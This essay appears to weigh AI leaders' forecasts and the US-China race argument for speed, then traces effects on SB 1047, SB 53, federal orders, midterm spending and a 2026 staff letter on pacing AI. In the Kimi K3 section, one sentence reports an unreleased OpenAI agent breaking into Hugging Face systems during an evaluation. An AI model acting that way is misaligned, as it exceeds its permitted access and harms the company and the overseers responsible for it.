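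This is a fair observation about style, and it applies to the cautious side as much as to Andreessen. Alarmed and optimistic writers can both leave out the middle of the range, including futures in which AI is moderately useful, moderately harmful and rather dull. But "deterministic" is too strong a word for a warning. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking will kill him unless he stops is not a fatalist, because the doctor believes the patient can stop. If such warnings counted as deterministic, nearly every call to action would too. Oldenburg and Papyshev also rely on a single text from each camp, and one would expect a manifesto to express less doubt than other kinds of writing.

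The three forecasts have the same structure, but the evidence may support some better than others. The way to find out is to compare forecasts with what happened.

### Which predictions have come true?

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2025 had already brought agents able to do real cognitive work and that writing computer code would never be the same. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world.

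The forecast about insights came true in mathematics a few weeks early. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computing. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in "The Mathocalypse" that a specialist who had worked on the problem for years said the proof contained a completely new construction. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis had been open since 1859. A computer can check the proof line by line, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". LaCroix and colleagues maintain that artificial intelligence, as companies advertise it, doesn't exist. Readers can still argue about the word "intelligence", but they can no longer dismiss the promised discoveries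 as mere rhetoric.

Coding has changed about as much as Altman said it would. "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, though a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the changes. "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46 per cent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. That is a large improvement, but still some way from the decade of research in a year that Altman imagined.

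Robots are not forecast to arrive until 2027. Google DeepMind reports in "Gemini Robotics 2.5" (November 2026) that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success, so that forecast looks reasonable too.

Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". He kept the same definition of powerful AI in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, so his forecast can be checked against it. Models have met one of its tests, proving unsolved theorems, but not all of them. Epoch AI's "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026) found that none of six recent models reached the standard Epoch expects of its own staff on any task drawn from its work. The models tended to rely on first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. Amodei's definition, which compares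 powerful AI to a Nobel laureate, didn't allow for a system that can prove unsolved theorems but can't write a good research report.

The date Altman forecast for superintelligence hasn't arrived yet. If "a few thousand days" means two or three thousand, it falls between March 2030 and December 2032. According to Fortune, Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive around 2029 and that humans and computers would merge around 2045, so Altman's date is between those two.

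The promise of cheap AI has been only partly fulfilled. Altman wrote in 2025 that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", borrowing a phrase that Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used about electricity in 1954. Households still pay for electricity by the amount they use. Simple AI questions are cheap to answer. By Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, a dollar's worth of electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour would cover about 20,000 of them. But the median OpenAI researcher now uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The cost of a given level of ability has fallen quickly, but the most useful work takes far more computing than a single question. Altman's phrase uses "intelligence" for both a chatbot's answer and the ability to do a scientist's job, and only the first is nearly free.

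Of these promises, shared prosperity has the least evidence behind it so far. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026), which is good evidence that people find AI useful but little evidence about their incomes. Andreessen predicted in June 2023 that AI would bring new jobs and higher wages. The United States now has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because firms hired fewer people, according to "1m+ missing jobs" (Axios, November 2026). The researchers call AI a possible cause, not a proven one, and a few years is too short a time to judge a technology of this kind. The shortfall is also consistent with Altman's prediction that whole classes of jobs would disappear.

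Altman argues that people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution, and that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. This is right about the long run, but it leaves out the people who were lamplighters at the time. The economic historian Robert Allen points out that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. A child who started work in 1780 would have been old before the gains reached ordinary workers.

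The most successful forecasts have been about what AI can do, and people who fear AI made many of the same ones. Yudkowsky and Amodei both expected machines to become extremely capable, and both saw that as a reason to worry. The success of these predictions is therefore a reason to take Altman's next forecast about capability seriously, but not a reason to choose speed over caution. His forecast about prosperity has no date and no measure, so nothing that happens next year could count against it. He could fix that by specifying both, for example by predicting the median real wage in 2035.

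## Is the race with China a reason to go faster?

Someone who distrusts Altman's promises and is nervous about AI may still want the United States to build it quickly, because otherwise China might build it first. American officials rely on this argument more than any other, and it doesn't require anybody to like AI. In full, it goes like this:

1. China will develop advanced AI whatever the United States does.
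2. The country that leads in AI will gain power that lasts.
3. American restraint would therefore prevent nothing and would only hand the lead to China.

### The official versions

In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, though he added that not all safety concerns should be dismissed (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). Without naming China, he warned that buying technology from "authoritarian regimes" means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He spent longer on European regulation than on those regimes.

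*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), published that July, opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The reason it gives for winning is that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. But the plan also calls for research on controlling AI systems, federal tests of whether the strongest models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. It treats the dangers in American models as a preview of what adversaries will soon have. The barriers it wants removed are "unnecessary" ones, so a reader can accept the plan and still support some safety rules.

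Officials were blunter in 2026. On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who bring up "things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). By the end of the month, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with Xi Jinping's.

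### When does racing pay?

A simple game shows what the argument depends on. The United States and China each choose to be careful or to race. In each cell of the table, the first number is what the United States gets and the second is what China gets.

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 4, 4 | 0, x |
| United States races | x, 0 | 2, 2 |

The race with China can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that if China is careful, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by being careful. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both were careful.

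Now suppose x is 3. Racing is still the best response to a rival who races, but the best response to a careful rival is to be careful, since 4 is more than 3. If both are careful, neither has a reason to switch, so they only need to trust each other. Let q be the probability that China will be careful. Caution yields 4q on average and racing yields 3q + 2(1 − q), so caution is better if q is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare.

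People who say "whoever wins AI wins" are in effect claiming that x is 5, while those who call the contest a suicide race are claiming that it is 3 or less. The slogans themselves are not evidence for either value.

The value of x depends on how much the winner gains and how likely a hurried winner is to cause a disaster. Suppose that winning is worth 6 and that a disaster leaves the winner with nothing. If hurrying brings a one-in-six chance of disaster, x is 5, and if the chance is one in two, x is 3. The answer changes at one in three, where x is 4. A smaller prize also lowers x. If the risk stays at one in six but winning is worth only 3.6, perhaps because the lead soon disappears, x is again 3.

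Even when x is 5, two countries can keep to a bargain if they will face the same choice many times. A country that breaks it gains one point now (5 instead of 4) but loses two points in every later round if the other side responds by racing from then on. This works only if each country can see what the other is doing and there are later rounds, which there won't be if the first winner gains permanent power.

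### Would a lead last?

The best reason to expect a lead in AI to bring lasting power is that AI now does some of the work of building AI. If a lead of a few months lets one country's systems design better systems sooner, the gap could widen until no other country can close it. But this scenario also makes rushing more dangerous, because people would have the least time to check the systems when they were changing fastest. It isn't obvious whether the scenario adds more to the value of winning or to the danger of rushing.

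A more modest version of the argument doesn't need such a takeoff. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy co-founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, argues that AI is becoming part of the industrial base that supports economic and military power. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to fall far behind. But it makes AI more like steel or electricity than a race with a finishing line, and a country can be second in steel production and remain a great power.

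Past leads have been short. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and in that time it couldn't keep Stalin from taking control of Eastern Europe. The White House compares AI to the space race, but the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first human into orbit, and neither achievement gave it lasting power. Advanced AI might be different because, unlike a rocket, it could design its own successor. But that is a forecast, and the space race doesn't support it.

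### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has an ability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster if it wins. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

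Take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The team behind can win only by cutting its safety below s − Δ. It prefers to do this if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, which is what it would get by losing. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most

s = Δ / e

or 1, if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and the greatest possible enmity, safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

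This result supports a common argument for staying ahead of China, that a longer lead makes the leader safer. But the leader in the model is safer because it fears a disaster and uses its lead to take precautions. A government that thinks the warnings concern "things that won't happen" would have no reason to do so. In the formula, hostility also raises the risk by itself, so an official who persuades people that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe makes a catastrophe more likely.

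Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger. To their surprise, more information about the teams' abilities can too, because teams that learn they are nearly tied take fewer precautions. The model doesn't include inspectors who could confirm that a rival is taking precautions, or agreements that such inspectors could enforce.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can be harmful even if nobody is racing yet. It discourages cooperation and can start the race it describes, since each side hears the other's talk as a reason to hurry. In the stag hunt above, such talk does harm by pushing trust below two-thirds. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By 1961 satellite photographs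 had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build about a thousand.

Qi's article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, suggests how American talk of an AI race sounds in Beijing. The experts Qi quotes think Amodei and his opponents both want to contain China, and Qi describes Amodei's plea for a slower pace as meant to protect America's lead. State media might have written this even without American talk of a race. Companies also have commercial reasons to compete, so nobody can say how much of the present haste comes from such talk.

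### How large is the American lead?

The gap in computing capacity between the United States and China is very large. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's biggest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the equipment inside could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, or 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

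The paper gives a range of 36,000 to 141,000, roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. This compares two sites, not two countries, but the paper identifies only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed this one. National figures also show a wide gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, and thinks it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

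Chinese companies can also rent computing capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign capacity that China uses remotely at the equivalent of a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is more than twelve times the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site and nearly as much as Colossus 2. China also has plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen think this could help it narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026).

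The US lead in the models themselves is much smaller. In June, David Sacks put it at six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead*, the commentator Parekh (2026) estimates that the lead was three to six months before November, when Washington and the AI laboratories moved against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the copying of American models, and nine months afterwards.

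RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) helps explain why the two gaps can be so different. It argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A Chinese company can gather enough chips to train one excellent model but still lack enough to run thousands of experiments or serve hundreds of millions of users. How far behind China is therefore depends on whether power comes from having the best model or from using AI everywhere.

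### The Kimi K3 dispute

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3. Eleven days later it published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone could download and run it. K3 came first in a public ranking for building web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and cost less than a tenth as much as Fable to use. American AI shares lost about $470 billion in three days. The legal scholar Zheng Ge, a strong defender of open models, gave these figures in an interview published by Huxiu as *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026).

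Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, some of them in Thailand, and of distilling Fable, which means training a cheaper model on Fable's answers (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the distillation claim, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

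Americans then argued over whether to ban Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions. Nearly 200 start-ups warned the White House that a ban would kill American companies, because so many had built their products on Chinese models. Some officials thus used the race to argue both for fewer rules at home and for more rules on imports. A commentary, *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), objected that everyone outside the United States would keep using the models, and that a ban would undo progress in safety talks with Beijing.

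Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He reasoned that cheap models cut the leading laboratories' profits and leave them less money to build the next generation, and he was surprised that self-described accelerationists welcomed them. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, answered that open models slow the laboratories' profits but speed up the use of AI across the economy. Both may be right, in which case the policy that speeds up the development of new models differs from the one that speeds up the use of AI. The Action Plan, which Ball had helped to write, encourages American companies to release open models.

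K3 supports the claim that China will keep building, but it weakens the claim that a lead lasts. If Kratsios is right about distillation, it also weakens the advice to go faster. Moonshot would then have used an American advance to make its own, so faster progress in the US would have sped up progress in China too. Better protection against copying would widen the gap more reliably than going faster would.

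A country that rushes AI development can harm itself. The same month, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Hugging Face said it had used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, in its defence.

### What Chinese documents say

The 2017 national AI plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for China to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030 and to become "the world's primary AI innovation centre". That is the usual English translation, though the Chinese word for "primary" can also mean "major". American officials are therefore right that China wants to lead. In April 2023 the Politburo also called for attention to artificial general intelligence and, in the same sentence, to the risks.

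Most of China's detailed targets concern the use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. This looks more like a plan to modernise the economy than an attempt to reach superintelligence quickly. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan, China published a plan for global AI governance that included proposals for cooperation on safety.

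These documents are also meant to persuade, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in cooperation. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. The Chinese government's domestic policy is better evidence. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many AI services to the public. Much of this is censorship, which is weak evidence of how China would treat a risk of catastrophe. Still, Chinese companies produced K3 under those rules, so requiring approval before release doesn't by itself make a country lose the race.

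### Bargaining from a lead

An accelerationist can accept all this and still argue that the United States should not slow down, because nobody could check whether China was slowing down too. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it. On this view, the United States should stay ahead until it can verify a deal, and its lead will give it something to offer in negotiations.

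People who worry about AI make much the same case. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead, and describes a future in which authoritarian governments set the rules and use the best models for repression. Both also treat AI development as a race, and their arguments need the same evidence as Trump's.

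Verifying a deal would be hard but not hopeless. Cottier and Bye could tell from photographs which buildings probably held AI chips, and roughly how many. But the top of their range for the number of chips is almost four times the bottom, and a photograph can't show whether a chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find that out, inspectors would have to go inside, or chips would need hardware that reports on their use. Noahpinion's list also calls for faster work on such technology. Anyone who rejects a deal because it can't be verified has a strong reason to support that work.

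The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports the idea that a lead produces agreements. In 1946, when the United States had a monopoly, it offered to place atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The first treaties limiting the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. But one American advantage, progress in missile defence, probably helped persuade the Soviet Union to negotiate.

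The United States also has to use its lead to slow down at some point. If it can't slow down when China is close and sees no need to when China is far behind, the lead never makes AI any safer. A short pause now would still leave the United States ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would use up about a sixth of a nine-month lead, and nearly half of a three-month one. Ahead of a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that the dispute over K3 had by then put cooperation at risk.

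### Keeping the lead without dropping safety rules

The United States can also stay ahead by denying China advanced chips, without cutting safety testing at home. RAND judges that export controls have slowed China substantially and preserved the American lead, even though officials often took months to close known gaps. The Action Plan recommends stricter enforcement, including ways to check where chips are.

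In the game, such controls raise the payoff for being careful alone. If a careful United States facing a racing China got 2.5 instead of 0, caution would beat racing, which yields 2. With x at 3, the United States should then be careful whatever China does, without needing to trust it. With x at 5, it would still be tempted to race against a careful China, so controls alone would not be enough.

Export controls also have drawbacks. They don't cut off China's access to chips completely, as the rented chips show, and they have helped to make Huawei central to China's AI industry. They also add to the hostility that Armstrong and his colleagues found dangerous. A defender of controls has to argue that the longer lead is worth the added hostility. That is plausible while the gap in chips is so wide, but it will become less so if Huawei catches up.

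Sacks is right that some regulation could make the United States lose its lead. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and names grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as the domestic threats to that position. A rule that delays a power line for five years could do a great deal of harm to that lead, but requiring a company to spend some weeks testing a finished model does much less. The race is therefore little reason to treat the two rules alike.

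## Have these arguments changed laws, elections and public opinion?

Since 2024, advocates of rapid AI development have helped weaken a California safety bill, which the governor then vetoed, and have won two presidential orders. But they have twice failed to get Congress to block state AI laws, and have lost most of the close elections in which they spent heavily. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. It is hard to say how much the arguments contributed to any of this, because the advocates also gave money, one political party took up their cause, and AI itself kept changing.

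### SB 1047 and the claim about jail

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 to guard against disasters such as mass deaths from an AI-designed weapon. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to modify. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, have an outside audit every year, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled.

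According to The Nation (2024), critics said the bill would hand America's lead to China, destroy open-source development and let the state jail founders for innocent paperwork mistakes. The newsletter From the New World blamed "unscientific Doomer billionaires".

The claim that SB 1047 could send developers to jail had some basis in the bill's text. An early version required developers to certify their safety documents under penalty of perjury, and Chamber of Progress, a trade group, pointed out in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. Dozens of founders then signed a letter organised by Y Combinator that said developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software.

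Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) found that the slogan about jail misrepresented the bill. Perjury in California requires stating something as true while knowing it is false. A developer who honestly misjudged a model would have committed no crime, though one who lied about its safety plan might have. The slogan left out the reasonable question of whether such a lie should be a criminal or a civil matter. Some people feared that an ambitious prosecutor would abuse the provision.

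The claim still seems to have changed the bill. Legislators replaced the perjury clause with ordinary civil liability. They also dropped a requirement of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Opponents had said this meant proving that no possible use could cause a catastrophe, although the bill said it did not mean certainty. According to Brookings, this misreading probably played a role in the requirement's removal. But the amendment that weakened the bill most was made at Anthropic's request. It stopped the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices until serious harm had happened or was about to happen.

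Mistaken claims also gained authority as prominent people passed them on. *Lies and deception*, an article hostile to Andreessen's firm, describes how Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, approvingly cited members of Congress who had made false claims about the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and those members in its letter of opposition. Each new objector could make the case against the bill seem stronger, even though some of them were relying on one another.

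Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. By then the bill no longer contained the perjury clause, and Newsom didn't mention jail in his veto message. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also worried about holding back innovation, but agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He may have had reasons he didn't give, since he was under pressure from companies and from leaders of his own party. The evidence supports the view that the claim about jail helped to change the bill, but not that it caused the veto.

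### SB 53, a year later

In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) advised supporters of regulation to learn from the defeat of SB 1047 and tailor their next attempt. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Wiener then wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

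| | SB 1047, final version (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those spending over $100 million to train a model | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations, with the strictest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, and follow a safety plan | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
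| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| After something goes wrong | The state could sue over serious harm | Companies must report serious incidents, and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation |

SB 53 also applies only to the largest models, the feature Newsom had criticised in his veto message. This suggests he cared more about how much the law demanded than about which models it covered. Opponents of SB 1047 won a year's delay and a lighter law. Supporters had also learned about framing, since SB 53 has no perjury clause, and its revenue threshold made it hard to claim it would crush start-ups.

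### Orders from Trump and defeats in Congress

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed another order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made it policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and security. The order required officials to find and undo actions that hindered this policy, and to prepare the Action Plan that followed in July.

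The order combines the arguments from national rivalry and from abundance, but neither was needed to repeal Biden's rules. In December 2023 Trump promised to cancel them, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. Once he had won an election fought mainly over other issues, repeal was nearly certain. Accelerationists probably had more influence over the policies that followed, because some of them, including David Sacks, joined the administration.

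Congress was less receptive. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as a small part of a tax and spending bill that passed by one vote. Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the ban, argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in the race with China. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, answered that states needed their laws to protect children and musicians, and seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their powers. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

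That tally overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once a compromise with Blackburn had collapsed. Still, the argument about China failed in a Republican-controlled Congress, and opponents prevailed with arguments about children and states' rights rather than warnings of extinction. A second attempt, attached to a defence bill, failed in December. Both attempts failed despite the industry's spending. Technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of that year, according to Quartz.

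Trump then tried to achieve part of the ban by executive order. In the order, signed on 11 December 2025, he described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and complained that 50 sets of state rules were a burden, especially on start-ups. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked for a draft federal law to override state rules, but with an exception for child safety, evidently in response to the objection that had helped to defeat the ban in the Senate.

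An executive order can't override a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53, later the same month, and SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that federal AI legislation had stalled, although both parties agreed that Congress should set more rules. Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state laws in place unless it passed federal rules at least as strict as the company's own proposals. That November, supporters of a single national rulebook were still campaigning for it.

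The administration's conduct in 2026 didn't always match its words. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and split it into restricted tiers, after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These officials still wanted to beat China, but they seem to have reacted to what particular models could do.

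### Money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

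The accelerationists' opponents also had plenty of money. Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards, and its non-profit arm received $40 million from Anthropic, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Anthropic does not allow its donations there to be spent on elections, but Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Up to 6 November, Gage counts $27.9 million in spending by groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million by groups on the other side. Another tracker, which Stan and Sataua both use, puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats.

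Much of this money went to June's Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher rejected both companies' help in his victory speech and promised to regulate them.

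Many of the advertisements weren't about AI. AP found that advertising paid for by the AI and cryptocurrency industries in the Illinois primaries in March only occasionally mentioned those industries, and instead promised to fight Trump. A voter could like such an advertisement without accepting, or even hearing, an argument for faster AI. The choice of message suggests that the funders didn't expect that argument to win many votes.

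Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The table counts the general-election candidates Gage names as backed by either network.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

A candidate's party predicts 12 of these 13 results. Assuming that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose predicts only eight. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks opposed each other, Leading the Future's candidate won even though Public First had spent about three times as much. He was a Democrat in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Another winner was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. He took over Pelosi's seat in San Francisco, where a Democrat would almost certainly have won anyway.

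Two further groups, which attack candidates for taking the industry's side or its money, tried to defeat eleven candidates, and all eleven lost. One senator was on both lists. Nearly all were Republicans, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The exception was a Los Angeles Democrat, whose loss is weak evidence because it is only one case.

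Win rates from either side can also mislead, because a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI committees modelled themselves. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. Its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. Before the vote, Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

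### Data centres on the ballot

Voters had a more direct say on data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. They voted against them in 40 of 41 local measures, approving 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejecting 13 proposals that would have helped construction, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas, so the party wave can't explain these results.

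Leading the Future's most expensive defeat in the general election also involved data centers. The network and an allied group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won by about four points. The nickname may have helped, but Democrats also won in unexpected places that night without using a similar one.

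Polls gave different results on how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster whom Mills quotes, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. These results can both be right, because many people will agree that an issue matters when a pollster asks about it, but far fewer will choose it over the cost of living. Buchanan also found that voters named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries Democrats should crack down on.

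Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports a finding that looks stronger: 13 of the 15 House Republicans defeated by the time of publication (87 per cent) had records that the magazine scored as favourable to AI. But the magazine doesn't give the figure for Republicans who kept their seats. If 85 per cent of all House Republicans had such records, about 13 of any 15 losers would be expected to have them.

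The local votes are good evidence that people don't want data centres nearby, but weaker evidence of what they think about the speed of AI research. Residents complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and some in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless". Someone with all these objections could still welcome a cure for cancer that came from a data centre in another state.

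### The builders ask for a slower pace

The most important change of 2026 was among the people who build AI. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Another 90 signed soon after. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such work.

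Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the letter was a request to prepare a way to slow AI development, not to start slowing it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the companies agreed a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that none of them could risk slowing down alone.

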